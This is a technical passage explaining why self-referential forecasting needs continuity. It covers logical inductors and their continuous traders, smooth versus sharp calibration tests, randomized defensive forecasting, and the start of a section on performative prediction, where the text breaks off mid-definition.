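The prices on day n have to withstand traders who respond to those same prices. To make this possible, the definition of a trader requires the size of each order to be a continuous function of the prices.

Garrabrant and colleagues build these functions, which they call expressible features, from rational numbers and the prices of particular sentences on particular days. The permitted operations are addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two numbers, and 1/max(1, x), which allows division only by numbers that are at least 1. These operations are all continuous, so every expressible feature is too. For example, a feature can compute max(0, P₆(φ) − P₇(ψ)), but it cannot jump from 0 to 1 when a price crosses a cutoff.

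A strategy for day n buys ξᵢ shares of each sentence φᵢ at the current price, where ξᵢ is a feature and a negative value means selling. The trade is worth the sum of ξᵢ·(φᵢ − Pₙ(φᵢ)), where φᵢ counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. One such strategy buys the cheaper of φ and its double negation and sells the more expensive one, each in proportion to the difference in price. It profits from the inconsistency without any information about whether φ is true.

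### A sentence about its own price

Let χₙ be a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n, Pₙ(χₙ), is below 1/2. Gödel's diagonal lemma provides such sentences, which resemble the liar machine from the discussion of reflective oracles. Consider a trader that buys one share of χₙ if its price p is below 1/2 and sells one share otherwise.

- If p < 1/2, then χₙ is true. The trader pays p for a share worth $1 and gains 1 − p, which is more than 50 cents.
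- If p ≥ 1/2, then χₙ is false. The trader receives p for a worthless share and gains at least 50 cents.

So the trader profits at every price. If it waits for the prover to settle each bet before making the next, it never risks more than 50 cents, and its gains grow without limit. It would exploit every market, so if the definition allowed such traders, there would be no logical inductors.

A continuous version of this trader buys (1/2 − p)/0.01 shares at price p, up to a maximum of one share bought or sold. It trades as before when the price is at most 0.49 or at least 0.51, but places no order at exactly 1/2. At 0.495 it buys half a share and gains about 25 cents, so 1/2 is the only price at which it makes no profit.

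At that price χₙ is false, so anyone who sold a share for 50 cents would make money. Suppose a second trader has the same ramp shifted down, so that it switches from buying to selling at 0.49 and would sell a full share at 1/2. The two traders' orders cancel at 0.495, where the first buys half a share and the second sells half a share. The sentence is true at this price, so the first trader gains 25.25 cents and the second loses the same amount. Together they take nothing from the market, and if this continues, the second trader eventually runs out of money.

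### The Fixed Point Lemma

The lemma behind the existence proof guarantees such prices for any strategy:

For any trading strategy T for day n and any prices on earlier days, there are prices V for the sentences T trades at which T's orders are worth at most 0, whichever of those sentences are true or false.

The proof defines a map that raises the price of a sentence when T buys it and lowers the price when T sells it. If T(V)[φ] is the number of shares of φ that T buys at prices V, the new price of φ is

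max(0, min(1, V(φ) + T(V)[φ])).

The map adds a number of shares to a price, which makes no economic sense but works for the proof. With k sentences, it takes the cube [0,1]ᵏ into itself. It is continuous because T's trades vary continuously with prices, so by Brouwer's theorem it has a fixed point. At a fixed point, T buys a sentence only if its price is already 1 and sells it only if its price is already 0, so neither trade can make a profit.

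For the trader with the sharp cutoff, this map sends p to 1 if p < 1/2 and to 0 if p ≥ 1/2. Except at the cutoff, it is the same as the response map for the school where no forecast could match the students' chances. The trader's map also has no fixed point.

The construction also needs continuity because the fixed point may involve irrational prices, while the program has to output rational ones. The value of T's trade changes continuously with the prices, so rational prices close enough to the fixed point limit T's gain on day n to 2⁻ⁿ, and therefore its total gain over all days to $1. The program finds these prices by trying one set after another. Repeatedly applying the map might not work, because the prices could alternate between 0 and 1 forever, as the forecasts did with the steep ramp in the school example.

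To defeat every efficient trader at once, the construction gives traders limited budgets and combines them into a single trader that exploits the market if any of them does. It multiplies orders that might exceed a budget by a factor of the form 1/max(1, x), which keeps the response to prices continuous. It also drops traders that have already lost their whole budget. This discontinuity is harmless because it depends only on earlier prices, and the lemma requires continuity only in today's prices. When applied to outcomes that are later observed, the same construction is called defensive forecasting.

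Garrabrant and colleagues mention two other possible designs without developing them. In one, a trader specifies the set of trades it would accept at each price, and these sets must satisfy a closed-graph condition. This is free choice at ties. At a price of 1/2, the trader above would accept anything from buying one share to selling one, including no trade. But it would gain about 50 cents if the price were even slightly off 1/2, so a rational approximation to the right price would no longer be good enough in general. The other design is a form of mixing, in which traders see random truth values, drawn with the probabilities that the prices represent, instead of the prices themselves.

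### Theorems that need a margin

Many proofs about logical inductors still work when traders have to be continuous, because the traders can change their orders gradually between two prices. If a price fell below 0.3 and rose above 0.4 infinitely often, a trader could profit by buying below 0.3 and selling above 0.4, reducing each order gradually to zero between those prices. Another trader ensures that the price of a sentence the theory cannot refute does not tend to zero. For each k = 1, 2, 3, ..., it buys a total of one share at prices below 2⁻ᵏ, with its buying rate rising gradually from zero at 2⁻ᵏ to the full rate at half that price. These shares cost at most $1 altogether, but if the price tended to zero, the trader would accumulate an unlimited number of them.

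Results about exact cutoffs do change. Garrabrant and colleagues state them using a continuous threshold indicator, Ind_δ(x > y), instead of the test "x > y". The indicator is 0 if x ≤ y, rises linearly to 1 at x = y + δ, and stays at 1 above that. It gives no weight to cases that fail the test and only partial weight to cases that pass by less than δ.

**Paradox resistance.** For a rational p between 0 and 1, let the sentence χₙ be true exactly when Pₙ(χₙ) < p. Then Pₙ(χₙ) tends to p as n grows.

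If the price were below p by some fixed amount on infinitely many days, a trader with a ramp inside that gap could buy shares that always pay $1. If it were above p by a fixed amount on infinitely many days, a trader could sell shares that always turn out worthless. Closer to p, no efficient trader can reliably tell which side the price will be on. When p is 0.8, the fraction of true sentences so far comes close to 80% infinitely often. A sharp version of the theorem would require prices that even a trader with a cutoff exactly at p could not exploit, and no such prices exist.

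**Introspection.** Let φₙ be an efficiently computable sequence of sentences, let the endpoints aₙ and bₙ be efficiently computable from the prices by continuous features, and let δₙ be an efficiently computable sequence of positive rational numbers that tends to 0. If Pₙ(φₙ) is between aₙ and bₙ and more than δₙ from both, the price on day n of the sentence "aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ" is within εₙ of 1. If Pₙ(φₙ) is outside the interval by at least δₙ, the price of that sentence is within εₙ of 0. The error εₙ tends to 0 as n grows.

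The theorem must leave open what happens within δₙ of an endpoint, as the sentence χₙ with p = 1/2 shows. This sentence is the claim that its own price is below 1/2. Without the margin, a price below 1/2 would have to be close to 1, and a price of 1/2 or more would have to be close to 0.

**Recurring calibration.** Suppose the theory can prove or refute each φₙ, and let a < b be rational numbers. Give day n a weight equal to the smaller of Ind_δₙ(Pₙ(φₙ) > a) and Ind_δₙ(Pₙ(φₙ) < b), where δₙ is positive and efficiently computable. If the weights sum to infinity, then the weighted fraction of true sentences comes arbitrarily close to the interval [a, b] infinitely often, and if the fraction converges, its limit is in [a, b].

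A calibration test with sharp cutoffs counts each day fully or not at all. For χₙ with p = 1/2, such a test could count only the days on which the price is between 0.4 and 0.5. There are infinitely many of these days, because the price tends to 1/2 and infinitely many of the sentences are true. But χₙ is true on all of them, so the fraction of true sentences is 100% instead of between 40% and 50%. A logical inductor can therefore fail badly on a sharp calibration test while passing every efficient continuous one.

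The theorem also shows how close to 1/2 the price has to be. The weighted fraction for the interval from 0.4 to 0.5 must be 100%, so the weights cannot add up to infinity. With δₙ = 2⁻ⁿ, every late day on which the price is at least 2⁻ⁿ below 1/2 has weight 1, so there are only finitely many such days. By the same argument for the interval from 0.5 to 0.6, the price is at least 2⁻ⁿ above 1/2 on only finitely many days. From some day onward, the price on day n is therefore within 2⁻ⁿ of 1/2.

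**Self-trust.** Let m be a later day that depends on n in an efficiently computable way, and let Iₙ be Ind_δₙ(Pₘ(φₙ) > pₙ), which is positive only if the later price of φₙ is above pₙ. Let Eₙ be the expected value according to the prices on day n. Then

Eₙ(φₙ·Iₙ) ≥ pₙ·Eₙ(Iₙ),

up to an error that tends to 0. Roughly, given that φₙ will later have a probability above pₙ, its probability today is at least about pₙ.

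Suppose φₙ is true exactly when its later price Pₘ(φₙ) is below 1/2. A sharp indicator is 1 when the later price is at least 1/2 and 0 otherwise. φₙ is then false whenever the indicator is 1, so the left side of the inequality tends to 0. The expected value of the indicator is about 1/2, so with pₙ = 1/2 the right side tends to about 1/4, and the inequality fails. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the sharp version would also be undesirable. A reasoner should give φₙ a very low probability if it learns that the later price will be exactly 1/2, and about 1/2 if it learns only that the later price will be extremely close to 1/2.

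### The probabilistic truth predicate

An earlier result about self-reference used the second repair. The logician Alfred Tarski showed that no sufficiently expressive language can contain its own truth predicate, because the language could then express the liar paradox. Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász replaced truth with probability in a draft that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013). They added a symbol P, for the probability of the language's sentences, to the language itself and asked whether the probabilities assigned to sentences about P could be accurate.

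A probability assignment P cannot be exactly right about its own values. The forum post *Walkthrough of Definability of Truth* explains why with a sentence G that is true exactly when P(G) < 1. Suppose P gives probability 1 to every true statement about its own values and 0 to every false one. If P(G) is below 1, then G is true, so P(G) must be 1. If P(G) is 1, then G is false, so P(G) must be 0.

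Christiano and colleagues therefore require less:

If a < P(φ) < b for rational numbers a and b, then P gives probability 1 to the sentence "a < P(φ) < b".

Let G now be true exactly when P(G) < p, for some p strictly between 0 and 1. As with the liar machine, a value on either side of p would contradict itself, so P(G) must equal p. This value is consistent because an open interval that ends at p does not contain p, so the condition does not settle the probability of "P(G) < p". P assigns probability 1 to P(G) being within any given distance of p, but it does not assign probability 1 to any one of P(G) < p, P(G) = p or P(G) > p. Closed intervals would bring the contradiction back, because p belongs to the interval from p to 1. P would then have to assign probability 1 to P(G) ≥ p, which would make P(G) equal 0 instead of p.

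The existence proof also relies on the intervals being open. It maps each consistent probability assignment P to the set of all assignments that give probability 1 to the required statements about P's values. This set is convex and never empty. If P(φ) is strictly between a and b, every assignment close enough to P also gives φ a probability strictly between a and b, so the map's graph is closed. The infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem then provides an assignment that belongs to its own set and so meets the condition.

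This P never errs by more than an infinitely small amount, while a logical inductor has a margin of error that shrinks from day to day. But no program can compute P, because it has to give probability 1 to every theorem and 0 to every sentence the theory refutes. P also cannot give probability 1 to the general statement that it meets the condition, since that would lead to a contradiction. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows further that P cannot give any positive probability to being both consistent and right about itself in this sense. Catrin Campbell-Moore's *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (2015) instead allows the language to leave the probability of some sentences undetermined within a range.

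### Acting when a price crosses a cutoff

The restriction on traders does not apply to whoever uses the prices. Suppose the school from the earlier example uses the price of "student n will graduate" on day n as its forecast, and helps the student only if this price is below 1/2. The sentence is then true exactly when its price is below 1/2, so the price eventually comes within 2⁻ⁿ of 1/2. Whether the student gets help depends on a difference from 1/2 that no efficient trader can exploit and that the criterion does not determine. Two logical inductors with almost identical prices could lead the school to treat the same student differently.

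Replacing the cutoff with a gradual ramp would again make 1/2 a correct forecast, but only if the market could not predict the random number that decides who gets help. The school could ensure this by, for example, drawing the number after the market sets the price.

Agents that use a logical inductor to compare their own actions can also fail to choose the better one. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes an agent that chooses between 5 and 10 and receives a tenth of the number as utility. It takes 5 if its expected utility is higher given that it takes 5 than given that it takes 10, and otherwise it takes 10. It should end up taking 10, but with some logical inductors it does not. If the prices imply a lower utility for taking 10 than for taking 5, the agent takes 5. A trader could bet that the estimate for 10 is too low, but the bet is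 conditional on the agent taking 10, so it is called off every time and the trader gains nothing.

Making the agent's choice continuous in the two estimates would not by itself correct those estimates. The expected value given that the agent takes 10 is a ratio whose denominator is the probability of taking 10. As that probability approaches 0, tiny changes in price can move the ratio anywhere between 0 and 1. Traders cannot compute such a ratio when its denominator is near 0, because their only form of division is 1/max(1, x). Garrabrant and colleagues had already left open how a logical inductor should judge the consequences of something it will come to regard as impossible. Their criterion guarantees little about probabilities conditional on sentences whose probability tends to 0.

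One reader replied to Garrabrant that agents based on modal logic or a halting oracle can solve the problem without the usual extra rule that an agent must take any action it can prove it will not take. The reader concluded that at least this obstacle comes from approximating ideal reasoning and not from the ideal itself.

Garrabrant's second obstacle concerns updateless agents, which follow the policy that looked best before they learned certain facts. In counterlogical mugging, a predictor asks the agent for money because some digit of π is even. Had the digit been odd, the predictor would have paid the agent a larger sum, but only if the agent is the kind that pays when asked. To see why it might pay, the agent has to consult its beliefs from before it computed the digit. On an early day, a logical inductor has only a finite table of probabilities, which may not cover that digit. *UDT1.01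 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs* proposes storing an algorithm for each day instead of a table. The agent can later query its early beliefs about a distant digit, and the algorithm may take longer for more distant digits.

The survey *Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests using logical inductors in games between programs that can read each other's code. An earlier design, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, so within a given time limit it either has the proof or doesn't. A logical inductor would let an agent assign a probability to its opponent cooperating while the search for a proof is still under way.

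The agent still has to turn that price into an action. Suppose it cooperates when the price is above 1/2. Against a copy of itself, a price near 1 makes both cooperate and a price near 0 makes both defect, so either price turns out to be right. But against an opponent that does the opposite of what the agent does, the sentence "my opponent will cooperate" is true exactly when its price is at most 1/2. The price then tends to 1/2, and the agent's action each day depends on whether that day's price is above 1/2.

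## Calibrated forecasts under sharp tests

The sharp calibration test that a logical inductor can fail is the usual one in the study of forecasting. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a forecast of 30%, and similarly for every other forecast. To state this exactly, let p₁, p₂, … be the forecasts and ω₁, ω₂, … the outcomes, with 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. For an interval I of forecasts, let I(p) be 1 if p is in I and 0 otherwise. The forecasts are calibrated if, for every interval I that they enter infinitely often, the ratio

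(I(p₁)·(ω₁ − p₁) + … + I(pₙ)·(ωₙ − pₙ)) / (I(p₁) + … + I(pₙ))

tends to 0 as n grows. This is an indicator test, in which I(p) jumps between 0 and 1 at the ends of the interval.

A calibrated forecaster can know little about the weather. If it rains every other day, someone who always forecasts 50% is calibrated. A test with the single interval [0,1] is even easier to pass, because it only compares the average forecast with the frequency of rain. Perdomo and Recht (*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, 2025) point out that a forecaster can pass it by repeating the previous day's outcome, since the two then differ by at most 1/T over T days.

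Calibration still helps people who act on forecasts. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) gives the example of a traveller who lands in a new city. If the local forecasts are calibrated, the traveller can unpack an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 70%, without first studying the forecaster's record.

### The Oakes and Dawid example

In 1985 D. Oakes and A. P. Dawid showed that no deterministic forecasting method is calibrated on every sequence of outcomes. Take any method that computes each forecast from the past, and let

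ωₙ = 1 if pₙ < 1/2, and ωₙ = 0 if pₙ ≥ 1/2.

Every forecast below 1/2 is then too low by more than 1/2, and every other forecast is too high by at least 1/2. At least one of the intervals [0, 1/2) and [1/2, 1] contains infinitely many of the forecasts, and the average error in that interval is always at least 1/2.

This can happen even when the forecasts don't affect the weather. Anyone who knows a deterministic method can work out the whole sequence in advance and write it down, and the method will do just as badly on it.

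### Randomizing between neighbouring forecasts

In a paper published in 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can be calibrated, to any desired precision and whatever the outcomes are, by drawing each forecast at random. The result holds even if whoever chooses the outcome knows the past and the probabilities of the draw, as long as they choose without seeing the forecast drawn.

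Foster and Hart give a particularly simple method in which the forecasts are multiples of 1/N. For each forecast c, the forecaster tracks the excess G(c), the number of rainy days on which the forecast was c minus c times the total number of days with that forecast. If some forecast has an excess of 0, the forecaster uses it. Otherwise G(0) is positive and G(1) is negative, so there are two neighbouring forecasts where the lower has a positive excess and the upper has a negative one. The forecaster picks one of these two at random, with probabilities that make the average excess zero.

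Suppose the forecasts are in tenths, and that it rained on 5 of the 10 days with a forecast of 0.4 and on 3 of the 10 days with a forecast of 0.5. The excesses are 5 − 4 = 1 and 3 − 5 = −2, so the forecaster chooses 0.4 with probability 2/3 and 0.5 with probability 1/3. To see why this works, consider the sum of the squared excesses, which a day with forecast c and outcome ω changes by

2G(c)·(ω − c) + (ω − c)².

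The second term adds at most 1 a day, which is negligible because the sum could otherwise grow like the square of the number of days. The average of G(c)·(ω − c) is

(2/3)·1·(ω − 0.4) + (1/3)·(−2)·(ω − 0.5) = 1/15.

The outcome ω cancels, so the result is the same whether or not it rains. A finer grid makes the result smaller. Foster and Hart call this forecast hedging. The forecaster makes today's error tend to offset past errors, without knowing what the weather will be.

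### Sceptic, Forecaster and Reality

A calibration test is one kind of bet against a forecaster. Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, studies bets in general, using a game between three players. Sceptic starts with a capital of 1, and each round has three steps:

1. Sceptic announces a bet that pays S(ω, p) if the forecast is p and the outcome is ω. If p is the true probability, the bet must not have a positive average payoff.
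2. Forecaster announces p.
3. Reality announces ω, and Sceptic's capital changes by S(ω, p).

Forecaster wins if Sceptic's capital stays bounded. In the continuous version of the game, Sceptic's bet S must be lower semicontinuous in the forecast p. Vovk shows, following a 1976 result by Leonid Levin, that Forecaster can then keep Sceptic's capital from ever rising by making a single definite forecast in each round.

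The proof is short when there are two outcomes. Let F₀ be the set of forecasts at which Sceptic gains nothing if the outcome is 0, and F₁ the set at which Sceptic gains nothing if it is 1. Every forecast is in at least one of these sets, because a bet that gained from both outcomes would have a positive average gain. The forecast 0 is in F₀ and the forecast 1 is in F₁. Lower semicontinuity makes both sets closed, and an interval can't be split into two non-empty closed sets that don't overlap. Some forecast is therefore in both sets, and Forecaster announces it. For more outcomes, Vovk uses a theorem by Knaster, Kuratowski and Mazurkiewicz, which is closely related to Brouwer's.

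In the Oakes and Dawid example, a share pays 1 if it rains. Sceptic buys one when its price p is below 1/2 and sells one otherwise. F₀ is then [0, 1/2) and F₁ is [1/2, 1]. They cover [0, 1] without overlapping, which is possible because F₀ is not closed.

In the randomized version, Sceptic's bet need not vary continuously with the forecast. Forecaster announces a probability distribution over finitely many forecasts, and Reality chooses the outcome before a random number generator draws the forecast. Forecaster also starts with a capital of 1 and may bet on the draw at fair odds. Vovk proves that, for any ε > 0, Forecaster can keep Sceptic's capital below 1 + ε times Forecaster's own. Sceptic can therefore get rich only if Forecaster does too, and with a fair generator the chance that Forecaster's capital ever reaches C is at most 1/C. Forecaster needs to randomize over at most as many forecasts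 as there are outcomes, and these can be arbitrarily close together, so two almost identical forecasts are enough for predicting rain.

Vovk derives this from the continuous version by spreading out Sceptic's bets. Choose closely spaced forecasts q₁, …, qₖ, and give each qⱼ a continuous weight wⱼ(p) that is positive only when p is near qⱼ. Let the weights add up to 1 at every p, so that they form what mathematicians call a partition of unity. Now replace Sceptic's bet with

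S\*(ω, p) = w₁(p)·S(ω, q₁) + … + wₖ(p)·S(ω, qₖ).

The new bet S\* is continuous in p. It is also almost fair, because a bet that is fair at qⱼ has an average payoff of at most some small δ when the true probability is a nearby p. By the continuous theorem, there is a forecast p\* at which S\* pays at most δ whatever the outcome. Instead of announcing p\*, Forecaster picks a qⱼ at random, using the smoothing weights wⱼ(p\*) as probabilities. Sceptic's average gain from the original bet then equals S\*(ω, p\*), so it is at most δ.

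Take the Oakes and Dawid bet again, with forecasts in hundredths. The new bet blends the purchase at 0.49 with the sale at 0.50, and halfway between them it pays

(1/2)·(ω − 0.49) − (1/2)·(ω − 0.50) = 0.005,

whether or not it rains. So Forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 0.49 and 0.50, and Sceptic gains half a cent per round on average. With the two forecasts closer together, Sceptic gains less. A logical inductor cannot use this method, because traders see its prices before they place their orders.

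### Smooth calibration and leaked forecasts

Another option is to make the calibration test continuous. In *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, Foster and Hart (2018) consider a forecaster who said 30.01% on 200 days, of which 10 were rainy, and 29.99% on 100 days, of which 80 were rainy. Judged separately, both forecasts are badly wrong. But all the forecasts were close to 30%, and it rained on exactly 30% of the 300 days. A smooth test pools nearby forecasts in this way, with weights that decrease gradually with distance. In *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated*, Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026) define the smooth calibration error as the largest average of ψ(p)·(ω − p) that any 1-Lipschitz function ψ with values between −1 and 1 can give, where p is the forecast and ω is the outcome.

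Foster and Hart proved that deterministic methods can keep the smooth error as small as desired on every sequence. For example, a forecaster facing the Oakes and Dawid weather can say 50.01% on odd days and 49.99% on even days. It then rains on every even day and never on odd days, so every forecast is close to the overall frequency of rain, which is 50%.

Forecast hedging explains why a forecaster needs no randomness when the test is continuous. An indicator test records the errors for each forecast separately, so the excess can jump from one forecast to the next. If each day's error is shared among nearby forecasts with continuous weights, the excess becomes a continuous function G(c). A version of Brouwer's theorem then guarantees a single forecast c for which G(c)·(ω − c) is at most 0 for every outcome ω. Without continuity, the minimax theorem guarantees only a distribution over forecasts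 for which the inequality holds on average, up to a small error. The distribution is easier to compute than c, because linear programming finds it. With many possible outcomes, finding c is about as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, although binary search is enough for a yes-or-no outcome such as rain.

The difference matters when forecasts leak, meaning that whoever determines the outcome sees the forecast first. A leak doesn't hurt a deterministic forecaster, because anyone could already compute its forecasts and its hedging works for every outcome. But a randomized forecaster's hedging works only on average over the draw. Someone who sees the draw can make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 1/2, and the ordinary calibration error is then at least 1/2. No method is calibrated in the ordinary sense under leaks, but some randomized methods remain smoothly calibrated, such as one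 that draws only between very close forecasts like 29.99% and 30.01%.

Foster and Hart apply this to players who repeat a game and respond to forecasts of each other's play. If each player uses a randomized forecasting method that is calibrated in the ordinary sense, the long-run average of play approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which the players' choices can depend on shared random signals. If all players instead see the same deterministic forecast, calibrated for continuous tests, and their approximate best responses vary continuously with it, their play is close to a Nash equilibrium in almost every round. Continuity is needed both to make deterministic calibration possible and to ensure that when the forecast is close to the actual play, the responses to the two are also close.

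Smooth calibration also takes less data. Perdomo and Recht describe a deterministic method whose total smooth error over T rounds is at most √(2T), and *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) proves that no method can do better than order √T, even when the outcomes are fixed in advance. For ordinary calibration, Foster and Vohra's method had a total error of order T^(2/3). According to *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026), later work reduced the exponent slightly below 2/3 and showed that it cannot be less than 0.54389.

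### Forecasts on a fixed grid

Randomized forecasts can pass every indicator test in the long run only if the gaps between them shrink toward zero. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (V'yugin, 2008) proves this with a version of the Oakes and Dawid example. Suppose that in each round the possible forecasts are at least a fixed distance apart. A player called Reality knows their probabilities but not which one the random number generator will draw. If the forecast is more likely than not to be above 1/2, Reality chooses 0, and otherwise it chooses 1.

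Let A be the sum of ω − p over the rounds with forecasts up to 1/2, and B the same sum over the rounds with forecasts above 1/2. Let p⁻ be the highest possible forecast up to 1/2, and p⁺ the lowest one above it. When Reality chooses 1, the lower forecasts have a probability of at least 1/2, so on average the round adds at least (1 − p⁻)/2 to A and at most (1 − p⁺)/2 to B. A − B therefore grows by at least (p⁺ − p⁻)/2 on average, which is at least D/2. The same is true when Reality chooses 0. After n rounds, A − B is at least about nD/2, so A or B is at least about nD/4 in size. The error on one of the two indicator tests, averaged over all rounds, is therefore at least about D/4.

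For forecasts rounded to tenths, D/4 is 0.025. The forecaster can limit Reality to this amount by drawing 0.5 and 0.6 almost equally often. A slight tilt toward 0.6 makes Reality choose 0, and an even draw makes it choose 1, so the forecaster can arrange for rain on 55% of days. It then rains on about 55% of the days with either forecast. Each forecast is used on about half of the days and is off by about 0.05, so it contributes about 0.025 to the average.

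The ordinary calibration error is the sum of these two contributions, 0.05. A variant of Foster and Hart's method that uses average errors instead of total excesses has a long-run calibration error of at most 1/(2N), which is also 0.05 for a grid of tenths. They also show that no method on this grid can do better. If it rains each day with probability 0.05, the forecasts 0 and 0.1 are both off by 0.05, and the others are off by more.

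A forecaster who knows the number of rounds T in advance can choose the grid to suit it. Perdomo and Recht randomly round the forecasts of a deterministic, smoothly calibrated method. On a grid of tenths, 0.53 becomes 0.5 with probability 0.7 and 0.6 with probability 0.3. The chance of rounding to 0.5 is a continuous function of the original forecast, with a peak at 0.5 and a ramp on either side, so a sharp test of the rounded forecasts is on average a continuous test of the original ones. A finer grid reduces the rounding error but makes the ramps steeper, which weakens the smooth calibration guarantee. Perdomo and Recht balance these two effects with about T^(1/3) grid points, which gives Foster and Vohra's rate of T^(2/3).

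A forecaster may also be unable to do nearly as well as a fixed prediction rule if that rule is discontinuous. In an example from Vovk's *Predictions as statements and decisions* (2006), Reality announces a number x before each prediction, then chooses an outcome of −1 or 1 with the opposite sign to the prediction. The numbers x approach a limit so that each one is below the limit exactly when the outcome will be −1. A threshold rule with its cutoff at the limit is therefore right every time, while the forecaster is wrong every time. Vovk's guarantees cover only continuous rules. If predictions must be 0 or 1 and x can be any number in an interval, the only continuous rules are constant, so Vovk lets rules output probabilities instead.

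### What smooth calibration is worth at a cutoff

Foster and Hart argue that decision-makers lose little when continuous calibration replaces ordinary calibration. When the forecast chance of rain is near the level at which carrying an umbrella becomes worthwhile, the choice hardly matters, and there are reasons to randomize, such as learning the actual drawbacks of each action. A person who randomizes near that level responds continuously to the forecast and only needs to know roughly what it is.

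Someone who acts on a sharp cutoff can do as badly as possible by following forecasts with a small smooth calibration error. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) describes a forecaster who says 50.01% on half of the days, when it never rains, and 49.99% on the other half, when it always rains. The smooth calibration error is about 0.0001, but a person who carries an umbrella when the forecast is at least 50% is wrong every day. Ignoring the forecasts and always carrying one would be right half the time. A smoothly calibrated forecaster produces this same record against the Oakes and Dawid weather. The example refutes the argument that the choice hardly matters near the cutoff, which depends on the chance of rain really being close to 50% on each of these days.

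Perdomo and Recht prove that a person who treats the forecasts as true probabilities will do almost as well, on average, as with the best fixed action. Their proof includes among the forecaster's tests the difference between the person's loss if it rains and if it doesn't, as a function of the forecast. This function has to be continuous, but in the umbrella example it jumps from 1 to −1 at the cutoff.

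Adding random noise to the forecasts before acting on them restores a guarantee. Gopalan and colleagues show that if the forecasts have a smooth calibration error of ε and the noise is drawn uniformly between −σ and σ, then for any decision with bounded losses, reinterpreting the noisy forecasts can reduce the average loss by at most the order of σ + ε/σ. The σ term comes from the noise itself. The ε/σ term arises because noise turns the cutoff into a ramp with a slope of order 1/σ, and the smooth calibration error limits the loss such a ramp can cause. Setting σ = √ε makes the bound of order √ε.

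In the umbrella example √ε is 0.01, so the noise is up to one percentage point either way. The person then takes an umbrella 50.5% of the time when the forecast is 50.01%, and 49.5% of the time when it is 49.99%. They are right on 49.5% of days instead of none, almost as often as with a constant forecast of 50%. The original forecasts contained perfect information for anyone who did the opposite of what they suggested, but the noise destroys nearly all of it. Gopalan and colleagues' guarantee therefore compares the noisy forecasts only with reinterpretations of the same noisy forecasts.

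Hartline and colleagues prove that no method of adjusting the forecasts afterwards can guarantee a decision loss of lower order than √ε. Since the best smooth error ε per round is of order T^(−1/2), adjusting forecasts this way gives a decision loss of order T^(−1/4). They report that methods designed to minimize decision loss from the start achieve about T^(−1/2). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the two losses are about 0.03 and 0.001.

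Another approach is to use a calibration measure that detects the problem. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, propose the cutoff calibration error, which measures errors over whole intervals of forecasts. Unlike the ordinary calibration error, it can be estimated from data in general, and unlike the distance to the nearest calibrated forecaster, it provides guarantees for decisions. In the umbrella example it is large, because the forecasts above 50% cover half the days and are all wrong by about 50 percentage points. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) finds that the cutoff error's guarantee covers only reinterpretations that keep the forecasts in the same order. Covering all reinterpretations requires raising the error to a power of at most 2/3, which makes it harder to estimate.

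These guarantees for randomized decisions hold only if the noise stays hidden until the outcome is settled. If whoever controls the weather can see whether the traveller has packed an umbrella, they can make it rain exactly when the traveller hasn't, however good the forecasting method is.

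## Performative stability when responses are smooth

Calibration compares many forecasts with many outcomes, but an older question is whether a single published forecast can come true when people react to it. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasts with any authority could not come true, because people would act on them and change the outcome. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and Herbert Simon, who studied elections, replied in 1954, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in their survey *Performative Prediction*.

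Voters who read a forecast may shift toward the likely winner or the underdog. Let R(x) be a candidate's share of the vote after a forecast x is published. If R is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem implies that R(x) = x for some forecast x, where the graph of R meets the diagonal. Simon concluded that a forecaster who publishes that value will be right.

In 1982 the mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected to Simon's use of Brouwer's theorem because votes come in whole numbers. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) illustrates this with a town of ten voters, where a candidate's share can take only 11 values, so R cannot be continuous. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (Øfsti and Østerberg, 1982) also rejected Simon's use of the theorem, and Harel credits it with the point that voters see rounded forecasts. The economist Steven Durlauf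 said that Aubert's objection missed the point, but the cosmologist John Barrow still defended it in a 1998 letter to a newspaper.

The objection is correct, but whole-number vote counts alone cause only a small error. If the ten voters change their minds at different forecasts, the result moves one vote at a time. Where the graph jumps over the diagonal, it jumps by 10 percentage points, so some forecast is within about 5 points of the result. With 10,000 voters, some forecast is within about 0.005 points. A forecast of the average result can be exactly right. Suppose four voters support the candidate, four oppose her, and each of the other two votes for her with probability 1 − x, where x is her forecast share. Her expected share is then 0.4 + 0.2·(1 − x), which equals x at 50%.

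Larger errors arise when many people switch at the same number. Harel cites the common belief among retailers that many shoppers will pay $39.99 but not $40. People may also try to make a forecast fail. Grunberg and Modigliani accepted that no public forecast can succeed against someone who can always do the opposite, but they thought this had little practical importance. Harel disagrees and suggests that producers who face a price cap may create a shortage to discredit the official forecast behind it. This is plausible but, as Harel acknowledges, hard to verify, because the producers would hide what they were doing.

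### Stable and optimal models

Machine learning replaces the single forecast with a model that makes a prediction about each person. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, describe a model by a vector of parameters θ from a closed, convex set Θ. The distribution map D takes a deployed model θ to the distribution D(θ) of the data that its deployment produces. Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss of model θ on a data point z. Retraining replaces θ with

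G(θ) = the model φ in Θ with the lowest average of ℓ(z; φ) when z is drawn from D(θ).

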